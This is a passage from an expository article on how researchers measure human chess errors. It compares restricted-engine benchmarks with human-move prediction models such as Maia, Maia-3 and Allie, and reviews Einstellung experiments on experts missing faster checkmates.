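In the main analysis, the restricted engine and the strong engine are the same program searching to different depths, so they share a static evaluation. If Stockfish 8's evaluation is wrong for a certain type of position, the restricted engine is likely to choose moves that the strong engine also overrates. A player who judges such a position correctly and therefore plays a different move gets a negative deviation.

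To check this, Strittmatter and colleagues replaced the restricted engine with a 12-ply version of Komodo, which is reputed to play more for long-term positional advantages than Stockfish. The main pattern stayed the same, as the table above shows. However, Stockfish 8 still scored the moves, so the check does not correct for systematic errors in its evaluations.

Changing the engine had a much larger effect on the share of moves counted as deviations, which fell from 40% to 27%. The true share of moves on which players depart from their own best calculation can't be both, so the researchers' stated assumption fails for at least one of the two engines. The comparisons between situations can still be right if each engine's mismatches are about equally common in all of them. The similar estimates for being ahead, 7.9 and 6.3 points, give some support for this. But the overall share of deviations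 is weak evidence of how often professionals make errors of judgement.

A more basic difficulty is that the restricted engine searches every position to the same nominal depth, whereas good players look further in sharp positions and move quickly in simple ones. Strittmatter and colleagues designed their method to detect this kind of adaptation, so a player who directs their effort sensibly also produces deviations. Deviations therefore include some good judgement as well as errors of judgement.

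### Do shallow engines make human mistakes?

An engine can match a player's average strength yet make its mistakes in different positions. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) tested whether engines choose the moves that people choose. They drew 10,000 Lichess games from each of nine rating bands between 1100 and 1900. They excluded the first ten plies of each game and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock, leaving about 500,000 positions per band.

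Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of the players' moves when its search was limited to depths from 1 to 15 plies. The match rate did not steadily rise or fall with depth. Every version predicted the strongest players best, and for those players the one-ply version matched 39% of moves, the five-ply version 35% and the 15-ply version 41%. The 15-ply version is therefore the best choice for predicting a weak player's moves, although it plays far better than that player does.

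People notice the difference too. De Winter and colleagues (2024) had chess players face opponents without telling them which were human, and the players often called the moves of a weakened Stockfish "strange".

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a shallow engine to represent a weak player's limits. It is less clear how much it matters for the professional games, because the players in the Lichess study had ratings of up to 1900 and Stockfish matched stronger players better. Agreement on the exact move is also a stricter test than getting the same score, since a position may offer several equally good moves. The restricted-engine study would be biased if the mismatch were more common in some situations than in others. Nobody has measured this for professionals, but a 12-ply search may, for example, be better than a grandmaster at converting an advantage by tactics and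 worse at long-term planning, which would create a difference between winning and level positions even if the players were not careless.

### Learning from human games

McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia, the program that Sunde and colleagues used to judge what people find hard. Maia is a family of nine neural networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games by players in one band of 100 rating points. Each network takes the position and the last 12 plies as input.

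The Maia networks matched up to 53% of human moves. Leela Chess Zero, an engine whose network learns by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. Each Maia network was most accurate for players rated near those it had learned from, usually one band higher. Neither Stockfish nor Leela showed this pattern. Maia also predicted bad moves, including blunders, better than Leela did. Human mistakes are therefore partly predictable from the position, and shallow search approximates them poorly.

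Adding a small tree search to Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. People may still search, because a network trained on millions of their moves already reflects the results of any search they did, and further search shifts its predictions towards moves they would have missed. Other ways of adding search have improved predictions slightly.

Giving Maia the recent moves improved its predictions by about 3 points. A perfect player would hardly need them, because the best move depends only on the current position, apart from details such as repetition. People may stick to plans they have begun, which would be an error of judgement if the position no longer justified the plan. But earlier moves also show how strong or aggressive a player is, which would improve predictions even if nobody stuck to a bad plan.

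Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared Maia with later programs on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games.

| Program | Share of human moves it predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Maia-2 replaced the separate networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings into account. Allie learned from sequences of moves the way a language model learns from text. Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input, learns how the squares relate to one another, and uses the current position and the seven before it. Its lead over the other programs grows with the players' rating, so it may be a better benchmark for strong players than the original Maia, whose highest band ended at 1999.

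None of these programs could come close to 100% accuracy, because people in the same position make different choices. If 50% of players choose one move, 30% another and 20% a third, even a perfect model would predict their choice only half the time. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual measure of accuracy for missing this variability. For separating causes of error, it would be more useful to know whether a program gives each move the right probability than how often its top-ranked move matches the one played.

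Researchers have also tried to model individual players. *Matilda* (2026) reports that adjusting Maia to one player's games improves its accuracy by 4 to 5 points, but only with at least 5,000 games by that player. With about 1,000, the ordinary Maia is often better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) tries to reduce the number of games needed by first training Maia-2 on a set of well-documented players. *Matilda* combines Maia-3's predictions with an engine's search results to model how strong players and individuals depart from typical play. A program like this keeps habit and calculation in separate parts, so it might help researchers estimate how much each contributes to a player's moves.

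### What a human benchmark hides

Replacing the restricted engine with Maia would solve one problem, because Maia makes mistakes in roughly the same positions as people. Maia will probably miss the quiet moves that people overlook, so a player who misses one will show no deviation from it.

Using Maia as the benchmark would hide regular errors of judgement, because Maia learns every regular feature of human play, including those errors. Suppose 20% of players choose an inferior move in one type of level position, but 60% choose it in an otherwise similar position where they are ahead, because they have become careless. Comparing their moves with those of a restricted engine that finds the better move in both positions would reveal the carelessness. Maia would learn to predict the inferior move when players are ahead, so careless play would match the benchmark.

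The biases researchers miss by comparing players with Maia depend on how they use it. If they use just its most likely move, they miss a bias only when the biased move is the most common choice. If 30% of players were careless instead of 60%, Maia's most likely move would be the better one, and the careless players' errors would be visible. If researchers use Maia's full set of probabilities, they miss any bias typical of players of that rating, even one that affects only a minority.

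Maia and Maia-3 take the board and the players' ratings into account but not the time on the clock, so they cannot learn that people with a minute left play differently from people with ten. Lapses caused by time pressure, tiredness or mood could therefore still show up as deviations from the models' predictions. The effect of being ahead is the most likely to be missed, because the position shows who is ahead and the models can learn from it.

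The restricted engine shows how players differ from a shallow search, which may have little to do with human thinking. Because Maia shows how one player differs from others of similar strength, it leaves out whatever they have in common. Programmers could try to get around this by training a network only on human moves from level positions with plenty of time, then applying it to positions where players were ahead or hurried. None of these programs works that way, and such a network might predict poorly in kinds of positions it had never seen.

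### A better move within reach

Experimenters can show more directly that a player could have done better. They can alter a position to remove a suspected cause of error while keeping the best move equally hard to calculate, and see whether players then find that move.

This approach comes from research on the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method stops people from seeing a better one. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) describes the classic experiment, in which people had to measure out a given quantity of water using jugs of known sizes. After solving five problems with the same simple method, they received one that looked similar but needed a different method. Many said it had no solution, although people who had not done the first five solved it easily.

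In experiments published in 2008, the psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong chess players a position and asked for the quickest way to win. The position allowed a five-move checkmate using a well-known pattern, the smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king boxed in by its own pieces. It also allowed a less familiar checkmate in three moves. Many players found the smothered mate and missed the faster one. When the researchers changed the position slightly so that the smothered mate no longer worked, players of similar strength found the three-move solution.

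A limited horizon cannot explain why players missed the five-ply checkmate when a familiar nine-ply one was available. They found the shorter mate, at the same depth, in a position where the familiar idea no longer worked, and this was the only relevant change. The familiar idea reduced experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, although the strongest players were less susceptible.

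The players said that they kept looking for a better move after finding the smothered mate, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in that mate. They seem to have continued searching in the wrong part of the board, which makes it unlikely that they simply stopped at a good enough move, as a satisficer would.

Sheridan and Reingold tested when a familiar move keeps players from finding a better one. They gave experts and novices positions where the familiar move was either good but not best, or a blunder. When it was good, many players chose it and kept looking at it, though some experts gradually turned their attention elsewhere and found the best move. When it was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. The effect is therefore strongest when the first idea is decent, which limits how much a player loses by choosing it. In Bilalić,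 McLeod and Gobet's position, both solutions force checkmate, so neither a tablebase nor the Lichess scale of winning chances would count the familiar one as a mistake.

These experiments measure players' capacity by testing others of the same strength in nearly the same position, so unlike comparisons with a restricted engine, they don't require the assumption that an engine's limits resemble a person's. Their weakness is that they use only a few positions, which psychologists chose because they contain a tempting alternative. The experiments show that experts can miss moves well within their reach, but not how often this happens in real games, where nobody tells the player that a better move exists.
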